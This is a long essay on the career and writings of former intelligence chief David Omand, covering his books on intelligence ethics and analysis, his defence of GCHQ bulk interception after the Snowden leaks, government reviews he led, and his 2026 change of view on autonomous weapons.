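He got the theme of his first major book from a visit to Siena, where Ambrogio Lorenzetti's fourteenth-century frescoes show the effects of good and bad government. In *Securing the State*, Omand (2010) argued that good government needs public security, but that it becomes bad government if it fails to keep security in the right relationship with justice, liberty, privacy and civic harmony. He wanted Britain to move from the "secret state" of the Cold War to a "protecting state", which would use more open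 information, consult more outsiders and explain to the public what its intelligence agencies are for.

The book's most contentious idea is a bargain over personal data. If the public gave the state lawful access to the records of their daily lives, the state could pick out the few dangerous people and leave everyone else alone. Michael Clarke, then director of RUSI, could not tell in *The 9/11 Reading List* (2011) whether Omand was relaxed about this bargain or simply thought it was coming. Clarke admired the book but thought Omand had a great deal of faith in a government's ability to act rationally and not misuse its power under pressure. Omand's own evidence of "group think" over Iraq supports this objection. In later work, Omand responded by relying less on officials' good sense and more on law and independent oversight.

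Omand and Phythian, in *Principled Spying* (2018), debated the ethics of intelligence as a former practitioner and an academic. Mark Phythian is a professor of politics at the University of Leicester. They start from the problem that liberal states believe in universal human rights, but spy on people in other countries to protect their own citizens. They adapt the tests of just war theory, which philosophers use to judge when a war is justified and how to fight it. An operation needs:

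- a just cause, such as national security, and no partisan motive
- approval from a legitimate and accountable authority
- a reasonable prospect of success
- ethical risks in proportion to the harm it is meant to prevent
- as little intrusion as possible on people who are not targets
- no other way to get the information at a lower ethical risk.

They leave out the rule that war must be a last resort, because intelligence agencies have to collect information all the time, partly to prevent wars. The tests for proportion and intrusion work together on a sliding scale. An agency might keep the phone records of a whole region, but not the content of the calls, because it thinks this does little harm to each person. But before an analyst listens to someone's calls, the agency needs good reason to think that person has intelligence value.

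The philosopher Michael Skerker (2018), reviewing *Principled Spying*, thought Omand "too blithe" in asserting that merely storing data does not meaningfully infringe anyone's rights. Skerker agreed that looking at the data is much more invasive, but pointed out that nobody could look at data the agency had not stored. This is a serious problem for Omand's position, because a later government could loosen the rules and read what an earlier one had promised to leave alone.

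### *How Spies Think*

Omand began his next book after seeing half-truths spread on social media during the 2016 Brexit referendum and American presidential election. In an email interview with Erol Başaran Bural, published as *Interview with Sir David Omand GCB* (2024), he called the book a "manifesto for rational thinking". He thought a big decision has to combine a dispassionate analysis of the situation with what we want based on our values, and that people go wrong when they let their values replace the analysis.

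The book sets out a four-step method, which Omand calls SEES after the steps' initials. An analyst could use it, for example, when a country is moving troops towards its neighbour's border.

1. **Situational awareness** means finding out what is happening: how many troops there are, where they are and what equipment they have.
2. **Explanation** means working out why. The troops may be on an exercise, trying to intimidate the neighbour or preparing to invade.
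3. **Estimation** means judging how events may unfold, given the best explanation and some stated assumptions.
4. **Strategic notice** means identifying serious problems that might arise later, so that the government can prepare.

The first three steps work forwards from evidence about the recent past, and Omand describes them as a form of Bayesian inference. For strategic notice, the analyst works backwards from a possible future, such as the neighbour losing its main port, and asks what could be done today to make it less likely or less harmful.

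Bayesian inference is a way of revising a belief when new evidence arrives, based on a theorem by the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. The analyst starts with a prior, which is the probability before the new evidence, and asks how much likelier the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true

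The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from the book. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the troops will invade, or odds of 1 to 9. A report then arrives that the army is moving blood supplies to the border. The analyst judges that such a report is five times as likely if an invasion is coming than if it is not. The odds become 5 to 9, so the probability is 5/14, or about 36%. The report is strong evidence, but an invasion is still less likely than not because it was so unlikely at first.

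A second report of the same strength would raise the odds to 25 to 9, or about 74%, but only if it were independent of the first. If both reports came from the same talkative officer, the analyst would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

British analysts would call 74% "likely" or "probable". Joshua Huminski, reviewing the book for Diplomatic Courier in 2020, explained that these terms cover 55% to 75% on the British scale, and that "highly likely" starts at 80%. The gap between the two ranges is deliberate and saves analysts from arguing about borderline figures, though the American scale has no such gaps.

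By Bayes' rule, a proper search that finds nothing makes hidden weapons less probable. The reasoning about Iraq that Omand had criticised was wrong on this point. But analysts still have to estimate the initial probability and judge how far to trust a source. If they share mistaken assumptions, they can do the arithmetic correctly and still agree on the wrong answer.

Rodric Braithwaite, a former chair of the JIC, thought the most insidious trap in the book was "consensual hallucination", Omand's name for the instinct to believe what our group believes. In *Demystifying the world of espionage* (2020), he wrote that people can counter it only by rigorously examining their own weaknesses. Huminski admired the book but found its application of the method to everyday life forced, and suspected that the publisher was to blame. The complaint is fair, because the book promises to help ordinary people,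 and someone choosing a house or a job seldom has a stream of reports to weigh. The book was longlisted for the Orwell Prize for political writing in 2021 and won the Neave Book Prize in 2022.

### *How to Survive a Crisis*

Omand's 2023 book, *How to Survive a Crisis*, is about what governments and organisations can do with a warning. According to Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, he argues that intelligence methods can help people spot crises early and make them less devastating. He draws on his own time in government and on disasters such as the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the WannaCry cyberattack.

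He had been thinking along these lines during the pandemic. At the launch of *How Spies Think*, transcribed in *Book Launch* (2020), he said that Covid-19 had killed more British people and done more economic damage than any conceivable terrorist attack could. He suggested that officials who study natural hazards work in rooms next to those who assess national security intelligence. He thought most of what these officials need to know about distant risks is public and academics may well notice a problem first, but someone in government still has to work out what it would mean for the country.

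A serious objection to relying on early warning is that even if analysts see a crisis coming, politicians may find it too hard to justify acting until the crisis itself provides the evidence. The American commission on the September 2001 attacks called this the paradox of warning. Omand raised it himself in his interview with Bural, and replied that analysts need to get better at their work and ministers have to trust them enough to listen. Building resilience avoids part of the problem, because a well-prepared hospital is useful in many emergencies. It still costs money in years when nothing happens, and Omand knew from the Falklands how easily governments cut that kind of spending.

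King's College London lists this as his latest book. In December 2024 he followed it with a chapter on anticipating crises for a collection about resilience. He has also been editing a volume of a Cambridge history of intelligence with Peter Jackson.

### From evidence to action

In late 2025 Omand returned to the question of why warnings fail. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The making of an intelligence failure*, he divided the path from evidence to action into seven stages:

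1. Information that could reveal the threat has to exist.
2. The agencies need human or technical sources that can find and collect it.
3. Analysts have to explain what it means.
4. They have to estimate how events may unfold, including possibilities that are unlikely but serious.
5. They have to report their judgements clearly and without spin.
6. Intelligence chiefs have to make sure that ministers and commanders understand the message, even if it is unwelcome.
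7. The government has to be able to act, or at least to reduce the damage.

The first four stages roughly match the SEES method. The other three involve getting people to listen and act, which no analyst can do alone. A failure at any stage can ruin the whole effort. For example, if each stage independently succeeded 90% of the time, all seven would succeed only 48% of the time.

Omand gives examples of failure at different stages. In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden seal. Security staff X-rayed it and found nothing. It hung in his office for seven years while Soviet listeners used a cavity hidden inside it to hear his conversations. In 2022 Russia's security service apparently failed to tell President Putin that Ukrainians would resist an invasion, probably because its chiefs knew he would not want to hear it. Before that invasion the American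 and British governments took the unusual step of publishing their intelligence, but the French and German governments and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, did not fully accept it.

Omand worries most about the explanation stage. In an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, he cited the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Israeli military intelligence had reportedly seen Hamas fighters training and obtained a plan of attack. Senior officers explained these signs away because they believed Hamas could not mount a major attack and did not intend to. Omand suspected government policy had influenced them, since ministers believed they had already dealt with the danger from Gaza.

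Omand borrows a distinction between secrets and mysteries from R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War. An enemy's war plan is a secret, and a good enough source could obtain it. Whether a ruler will order an invasion is a mystery if the ruler has not yet decided, because there is no answer yet to obtain. Omand adds a third category, complexities, where the answer also depends on how the ruler expects other countries to respond.

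### AI and intelligence analysis

Omand expects generative AI to have a major impact on analysts' work. In the *Engelsberg Ideas* essay he names two uses. One is finding patterns in large data sets, as agencies already do when they use AI to identify military targets in overhead images. The other is automated causal reasoning, which would give analysts alternative explanations to test against the evidence.

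He had described the first use at the 2020 book launch, where he said that satellites and drones produce more images than any number of analysts could examine, but a program could report that a vehicle had turned up unexpectedly at a farmhouse with past links to a criminal gang. When Bural asked him in July 2023 about the advantages and dangers of AI for intelligence agencies, he answered more cautiously that it was "too early to say". King's now lists his current research as the use of generative AI and machine learning to augment traditional intelligence methods. He also commented on a draft of CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study that GCHQ and the government's Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute.

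The second use is more interesting because it would help at the stage where Omand thinks analysts most often go wrong. A program that suggested five explanations for a troop movement might stop a team from settling on the first. But Goodman and Omand taught their analysts Jones's warning that someone can always invent a coherent explanation for any consistent set of observations. AI makes such explanations easier to produce, so they are useful only if analysts look for evidence against each one. Omand advises analysts to prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Better software would not have helped much in cases such as Putin's, where the difficulty was telling a ruler something he did not want to hear.

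### Honours and a second degree

Omand's main state honours are in the Order of the Bath, which is mostly for senior officials and military officers. In 2000 he was knighted as a Knight Commander (KCB), the middle of its three ranks. In 2004, while he was Coordinator, he became a Knight Grand Cross (GCB), the highest rank.

Corpus Christi, his old Cambridge college, made him an honorary fellow, and he has honorary doctorates from the universities of Birmingham and Glasgow. The Birmingham doctorate probably came first, by about 2008, since an early biography on the KCSI site mentions it but not the Glasgow one. He had both by 2019, when he was also a Distinguished Fellow of RUSI.

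After leaving government, he also studied for a degree in mathematics and theoretical physics with the Open University, which teaches mainly by distance learning, and gained a first. King's dates the degree to 2008, though some accounts give 2007. He was about 60, and had turned down a PhD in mathematical modelling nearly forty years earlier.

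## Reviews and public positions on surveillance, drones and AI, 2009–2026

### Two reviews for ministers

Ministers continued to ask Omand for help after he retired. On 13 October 2009 the Home Office ordered a review of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a group of outside experts who advise on which drugs the law should control and how strictly, and gave the job to Omand. According to The Independent's *Review ordered into drug advisory council*, the review became public only after the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, had sacked the council's chairman, Professor David Nutt. The Home Office said that the review had nothing to do with the row, and the dates support this, since the review was ordered before Nutt was sacked.

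Other members resigned, the work stopped, and the coalition government restarted it after the 2010 election. In *Report of the 2010 NDPB Review of the Advisory Council*, Omand (2010) found that the council had done its job and was excellent value for money. The council cost about £152,000 to run in 2009/10, excluding the salaries of its Home Office staff.

His remit ruled out reopening the council's past advice, so much of the report is about how ministers should treat advice they dislike. He thought they could accept all of the science and still reject a recommendation, for instance because they cared more about getting people off drugs than about reducing the harm drugs do. But he thought they should talk to the chair and then write to the whole council with their reasons before commenting in public. They should also explain themselves to Parliament. He had defended a similar division of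 labour on the JIC.

In 2010 the Justice Secretary, Kenneth Clarke, asked Omand to review the supervision of Jon Venables, who was ten when he and another boy murdered two-year-old James Bulger in 1993. Venables left custody on life licence in June 2001, and the authorities recalled him in February 2010 over indecent images of children on his computer. According to Hansard (2010), Clarke told Parliament that Omand had found the supervision effective and proper, and that no reasonable regime would have been expected to detect what Venables was downloading.

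Harry Fletcher of the probation union Napo agreed. He told BBC News, in *Report finds no probation lapse over Venables images*, that only round-the-clock surveillance by 16 officers could have stopped Venables from drinking, travelling to Liverpool and collecting images. The Sunday Times Magazine (2011) called the 114-page report "very kind" to everyone involved. Fletcher's point is convincing about the computer but less so about the trips, because Venables's licence barred him from Merseyside, where his victim's parents lived. The magazine argued that he should have gone straight back to prison for going there. Omand was also judging a service that had been part of the Home Office, his old department, when Venables was released.

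### Bulk access and mass surveillance

In April 2012 Omand, Jamie Bartlett and Carl Miller published *#Intelligence* with the think tank Demos. They argued that social media posts could help the police identify crimes and give early warning of disorder, as Wired-Gov reported in *Demos publishes 'blueprint' for social media intelligence monitoring* (2012). They wanted the state to follow six principles, which Pack lists in *Former GCHQ chief offers six principles for online monitoring*. These closely resemble the tests in *Principled Spying*. One principle makes secret intelligence a last resort, so the police should look at what people post openly before using covert methods.

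The argument intensified in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the NSA and GCHQ were collecting internet traffic on an enormous scale. Omand became one of GCHQ's most prominent defenders. He told the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament that the publicity had caused an unnecessary "moral panic" (*Privacy and Security Inquiry Public Evidence Session 8*, 2014).

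He thought the critics were making a category error. As Omand (2015) wrote in *Evidence for the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament*, which he submitted in February 2014, mass surveillance means watching a whole population or a large part of it, and that requires human watchers. GCHQ had bulk access, which in his account works like this:

1. The Foreign Secretary signs a warrant, with a certificate describing the kinds of material that analysts may see.
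2. GCHQ takes in traffic from large carriers such as transatlantic cables. It cannot take only a suspect's messages, because the internet breaks messages into packets and mixes them with everyone else's.
3. Computers hold the traffic for a short time, possibly a day or two, because there is too much to search as it flows past.
4. They search it for selectors, such as the internet address of a suspect's phone.
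5. Analysts examine only the matches that the certificate covers.

The certificate has to be broader than a domestic warrant, which names a person or premises. Omand gave the hypothetical case of paramilitaries in eastern Ukraine who might be taking orders from Moscow. Nobody in London would know their names, so GCHQ could only describe to the Foreign Secretary what it was looking for and why it mattered.

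British law also separated communications data from content. An analyst could see that a suspect had visited Google or Amazon, but needed a minister's warrant to learn what the suspect had searched for or bought. Officials described communications data as everything "up to the first slash" of a web address. Omand warned against modernising the definition to match the looser American idea of metadata, because that would weaken the protection.

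Omand used the example of his bank card to argue that machine searching need not trouble anyone. He had no objection to his bank's software checking every payment he makes, with a member of staff getting involved only when something looks wrong, such as a purchase of herring in Sweden. The analogy is imperfect, because a customer agrees to the bank's checks and a bank cannot put anyone in prison. Omand also said that people would be right to worry if an authoritarian government with no oversight held the same data. His case therefore depends on the safeguards at least as much as on the difference between a computer and a human reader.

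Omand was stricter about data storage than GCHQ's allies, and opposed copying the American practice of keeping large quantities of data for very long periods in case someone wanted to search it later. This partly answers Skerker's objection that nobody can misuse data the agency has not kept.

He was less convincing on whether bulk interception works. Julian Lewis, a committee member, said critics complained that the agencies had published little evidence of success. Omand replied that 95% of criminal cases used communications data. But the police usually get such data from phone companies, about people they already suspect, so the figure is weak evidence for the value of searching cables to find new suspects.

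### Rule of law, regulation and restraint

Omand had been Permanent Secretary at the Home Office when officials drew up the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, the law that governed interception. In February 2014 he called it "bogus" to claim that the Act must be inadequate because it was older than Facebook. He advised Parliament to leave the Act unchanged and update the codes of practice.

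Seventeen months later, Omand made a different recommendation as a member of a RUSI review panel, which agreed unanimously that Britain needed new legislation. Nick Clegg, then Deputy Prime Minister, had commissioned the review, and the panel also included former heads of MI5 and MI6, an investigative journalist, a law professor and an internet entrepreneur. Its report, *A Democratic Licence to Operate*, set out ten tests for any law that lets the state intrude on privacy, starting with legality and necessity.

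Omand reduced the licence to three Rs, which IAI's *Under Surveillance* explains:

- **Rule of law:** clear, public legislation says what the authorities may do to get secret intelligence.
- **Regulation:** officials follow strict procedures for authorising each intrusion, and independent overseers check them.
- **Restraint:** the state is reluctant to intrude and never lets it become routine.

A court can enforce the first two, but restraint is mostly a matter of attitude, which outsiders find hard to judge in a secret agency.

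He also made his case abroad, as a member of the Global Commission on Internet Governance, which published *One Internet* (2016). He wrote a paper on digital intelligence for its research series, proposing common ethical norms for the agencies. Schneier, the cryptographer whose manual he had studied as Director of GCHQ, reprinted the paper's summary in *New Paper on Digital Intelligence*. In *Global Security Challenges and Data*, Omand (2016) argued that people must be able to trust the open internet as a place to do business. He had told the parliamentary committee that he was all in favour of encryption for this reason, but that it should not defeat a lawful warrant. He did not explain how a company could unlock encrypted data for a British judge without making it accessible to anyone else.

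Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act in 2016. The government had to admit to practices it had kept secret, including hacking into devices and searching bulk databases of passport and travel records. The Cipher Brief's *The UK Investigatory Powers Act* presents the new safeguards as making it impossible to misuse these powers against the general public, which no law can guarantee. Open Rights Group's *Submission to the IPCO request for comments on bulk warrants* questions whether the line between bulk and targeted surveillance is as clear as the law makes it. Agencies start with raw signals and can end up with a person's complete internet history and a map of their contacts, and it is difficult to say when in that process bulk surveillance becomes targeted.

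Court rulings have partly favoured each side. In a 2019 High Court case, the campaign group Liberty argued that the powers in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 were too wide and did too little to protect lawyers' and journalists' communications. The judges rejected its human rights challenge.

In May 2021, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the older system, which Omand had defended. Its position was close to his in accepting that states may intercept in bulk, and that collecting traffic and quickly discarding it is not a particularly serious intrusion. But it held that the right to privacy applies from the moment of collection, and that Britain had violated it. A minister, rather than someone independent of the government, had authorised the warrants, the applications had not specified the categories of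 selectors, and selectors tied to a particular person had not needed prior approval. Omand was therefore wrong when he told Parliament in 2014 that Britain complied "exactly" with the court's conditions, though by 2021 the new Act already required judges to approve ministers' warrants.

### The 2014 drones commission

During the debate over Snowden's leaks, Omand chaired the University of Birmingham's Policy Commission on drones. Its members included retired senior officers, academics, a lawyer from the human rights group Reprieve and a vice president of the arms company Finmeccanica UK. In their October 2014 report, *The Security Impact of Drones*, they concluded that remotely piloted drones raised no greater ethical problems than other British weapons, and that Britain should keep investing in them.

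In *An initial response to the report of the Birmingham Policy Commission* (2014), the campaign group Drone Wars UK objected that the commissioners had called British drone operations in Afghanistan "highly effective" without seeing any unpublished data on them. This is a fair criticism, particularly of Omand, the commission's chairman, who taught analysts to test their assumptions against evidence.

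The commissioners took a very different view of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. CNAS's *University of Birmingham Report on Drones* (2014) summarises their reasons. They did not expect that anyone could, in the foreseeable future, program such weapons to tell civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, or take proper precautions before attacking. The weapons might behave unpredictably in situations their designers had not foreseen. If one did something that would otherwise be a war crime, it would be difficult or impossible to hold anyone responsible.

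The commission knew the opposing argument that machines might one day react faster than soldiers and obey the laws of war better. It also recognised that some countries would ignore any restraint. It still wanted Britain to lead the arms control talks in Geneva, and Drone Wars UK supported this position. That November, Omand and three parliamentarians wrote to the Foreign Secretary. *Open letter to Foreign Secretary Philip Hammond* (Watson, West and Caton, 2014) asked for a national policy of keeping individual attacks under "meaningful human control".

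### A change of mind on autonomous weapons

Omand announced at the Cheltenham Science Festival on 3 June 2026 that he had changed his mind. He set out his reasons in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an essay adapted from the talk and published in Engelsberg Ideas.

Omand starts with the speed of modern weapons. A hypersonic missile can arrive seconds after radar detects it, and a swarm of drones can move faster than anyone can follow. A human "in the loop", who takes each decision to fire, would be too late. The human is therefore placed "on the loop", setting limits in advance, supervising the system and stepping in if something goes wrong. Omand regards this as a constraint of the battlefield rather than a policy choice.

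A person deciding whether to fire has to ask how certain the identification is, what the attack would achieve, how many civilians it might kill, whether another method would harm fewer, and whether there is time to wait. Omand sees these as trade-offs between values. In his view, human commanders could assign weights to those values, and an AI system could then be trained to apply the weights.

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows what he has in mind. Suppose the system scores a possible attack like this:

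score = confidence in the target × military value − weight on civilian harm × expected civilian casualties

Suppose the system calculates an 80% probability that a lorry is carrying ammunition, the lorry has a military value of 10, and the estimate of civilian casualties is two. If the commander has set the weight on civilian harm at 3, the score is (0.8 × 10) − (3 × 2) = 2, and the system attacks. If the weight is 5, the score is (0.8 × 10) − (5 × 2) = −2, and it holds fire.

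The system would log the weights, which Omand considers one of the best arguments for the idea. Investigators could see from the log what value the commander had put on civilian lives, whereas nobody can reliably reconstruct what a frightened soldier was thinking during three seconds under fire. If the machine makes a mistake, the commander who set the weights is accountable.

This answers only part of the commission's old worry about responsibility. Suppose there were four civilians near the lorry and the software had counted two. With the correct number, the score would have been 8 − 12 = −4. The log would show that the commander had chosen a weight of 3, which may have been reasonable, and that the mistake was in the count. Responsibility would then shift towards the people who built, tested and approved the software, and it might be hard to say which of them was at fault. A log of the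 count also does not explain how the software arrived at it, and Overton (2026) warns in *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* that AI systems are becoming harder to understand.

Logs also need to be checked against the actual results of an attack. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Unless the ministry finds out how many people an attack killed, nobody can tell whether the machine's estimates were accurate.

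Omand thinks machines can apply moral reasoning that humans have done beforehand, but he does not think they can be moral agents. He expects them to make mistakes, though probably fewer than people do. He also considers some settings much easier than others. For example, a mine tethered in a declared minefield at sea raises fewer problems than a weapon moving through a crowded city.

That last limit matters because most of his examples of unavoidable speed are defensive, such as a warship facing a swarm in the Strait of Hormuz or Israel's Iron Dome shooting down rockets. In these cases the attacker sets the pace, and the targets are mostly missiles and drones. His new argument is weakest for ground operations, the subject of the 2014 finding, because an army looking for fighters in a city can often choose to wait.

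Human supervision of AI may also be less effective than it sounds. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an estimate that AI could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person checking all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. A soldier under fire has about as long to decide, and Omand distrusts the soldier's judgement in that situation.

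Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars, rejects the idea. Glenton (2026), in *Former spy-chief-turned-arms-firm-adviser says military AI can be moral*, quotes him as saying that AI merely processes data and cannot make a judgement, and so cannot distinguish civilians from combatants or decide whether a loss of life is proportionate. Omand could accept that AI merely processes data and cannot make a judgement, since he agrees that machines are not moral agents. Like a smoke alarm, AI should be judged by how often it is wrong, even though it does not understand what it detects.

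But Cole's argument is stronger on the particular judgements. Whether someone is a combatant can depend on what they intend, and a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. Proportionality has no agreed unit, and the right weights can change within hours. Omand says that humans should keep adapting the weights to the circumstances, as they do with rules of engagement, but this takes time, which he also says they will not have. He expects machines to make fewer errors, and in the Guardian interview that Glenton quotes, he went further and suggested that the result could be "ethically superior to human decision making". Neither man offers figures comparing the mistakes of machines and soldiers, and without them Omand's expectation of fewer errors remains a hypothesis.

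Hale (2026), in *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*, reported in July that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a global ban on autonomous weapons as "morally repugnant", because only humans should take decisions about life and death. This is an objection on principle, which better software would not meet. Omand calls the prospect of such weapons shocking, but he sees no realistic chance of a treaty. He says Russia and China have already fielded weapons that can kill without a human in the loop, and asks whether European governments can in good conscience send their forces to fight without such weapons.

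Technology therefore only partly explains why he changed his mind. In 2014 he already expected some countries to defy an agreement, but still wanted Britain to pursue one. He also wanted humans to control individual attacks. He now asks for "meaningful human authority, although not individual human decision", and so has dropped the central demand of the letter he signed.

### Business interests

Critics of the 2026 argument point to Omand's work for companies that could profit from it. He sat on the board of Babcock from 2009 to about 2021. Glenton also names Paladin Capital, which has large interests in AI and cyber security, and cites a Campaign Against Arms Trade report that Omand worked with Leonardo (formerly Finmeccanica), but gives no dates for that work.

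These interests do not make his reasoning wrong, and his record is some evidence that they do not dictate it. He was already a Babcock director in 2014, when he opposed autonomous weapons in a report that a Finmeccanica executive also put his name to. Even so, readers of his *Engelsberg Ideas* essay in favour of military AI would want to know that he advises Paladin, which invests in AI. The biographical note at the end of the essay mentions King's, GCHQ and the JIC, but not Paladin.

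### A warning to central banks

In November 2026 Omand spoke at a Bank of England conference. Popowicz (2026), in *Ex-intelligence chief warns central banks to be vigilant*, reported his warning that attempts to destabilise the financial system are increasingly likely. Omand had already linked security to the economy in 2014, when he defined security for Parliament as including stable markets and businesses confident enough to invest. He also said that the economy would be in serious trouble if people lost confidence in the internet.
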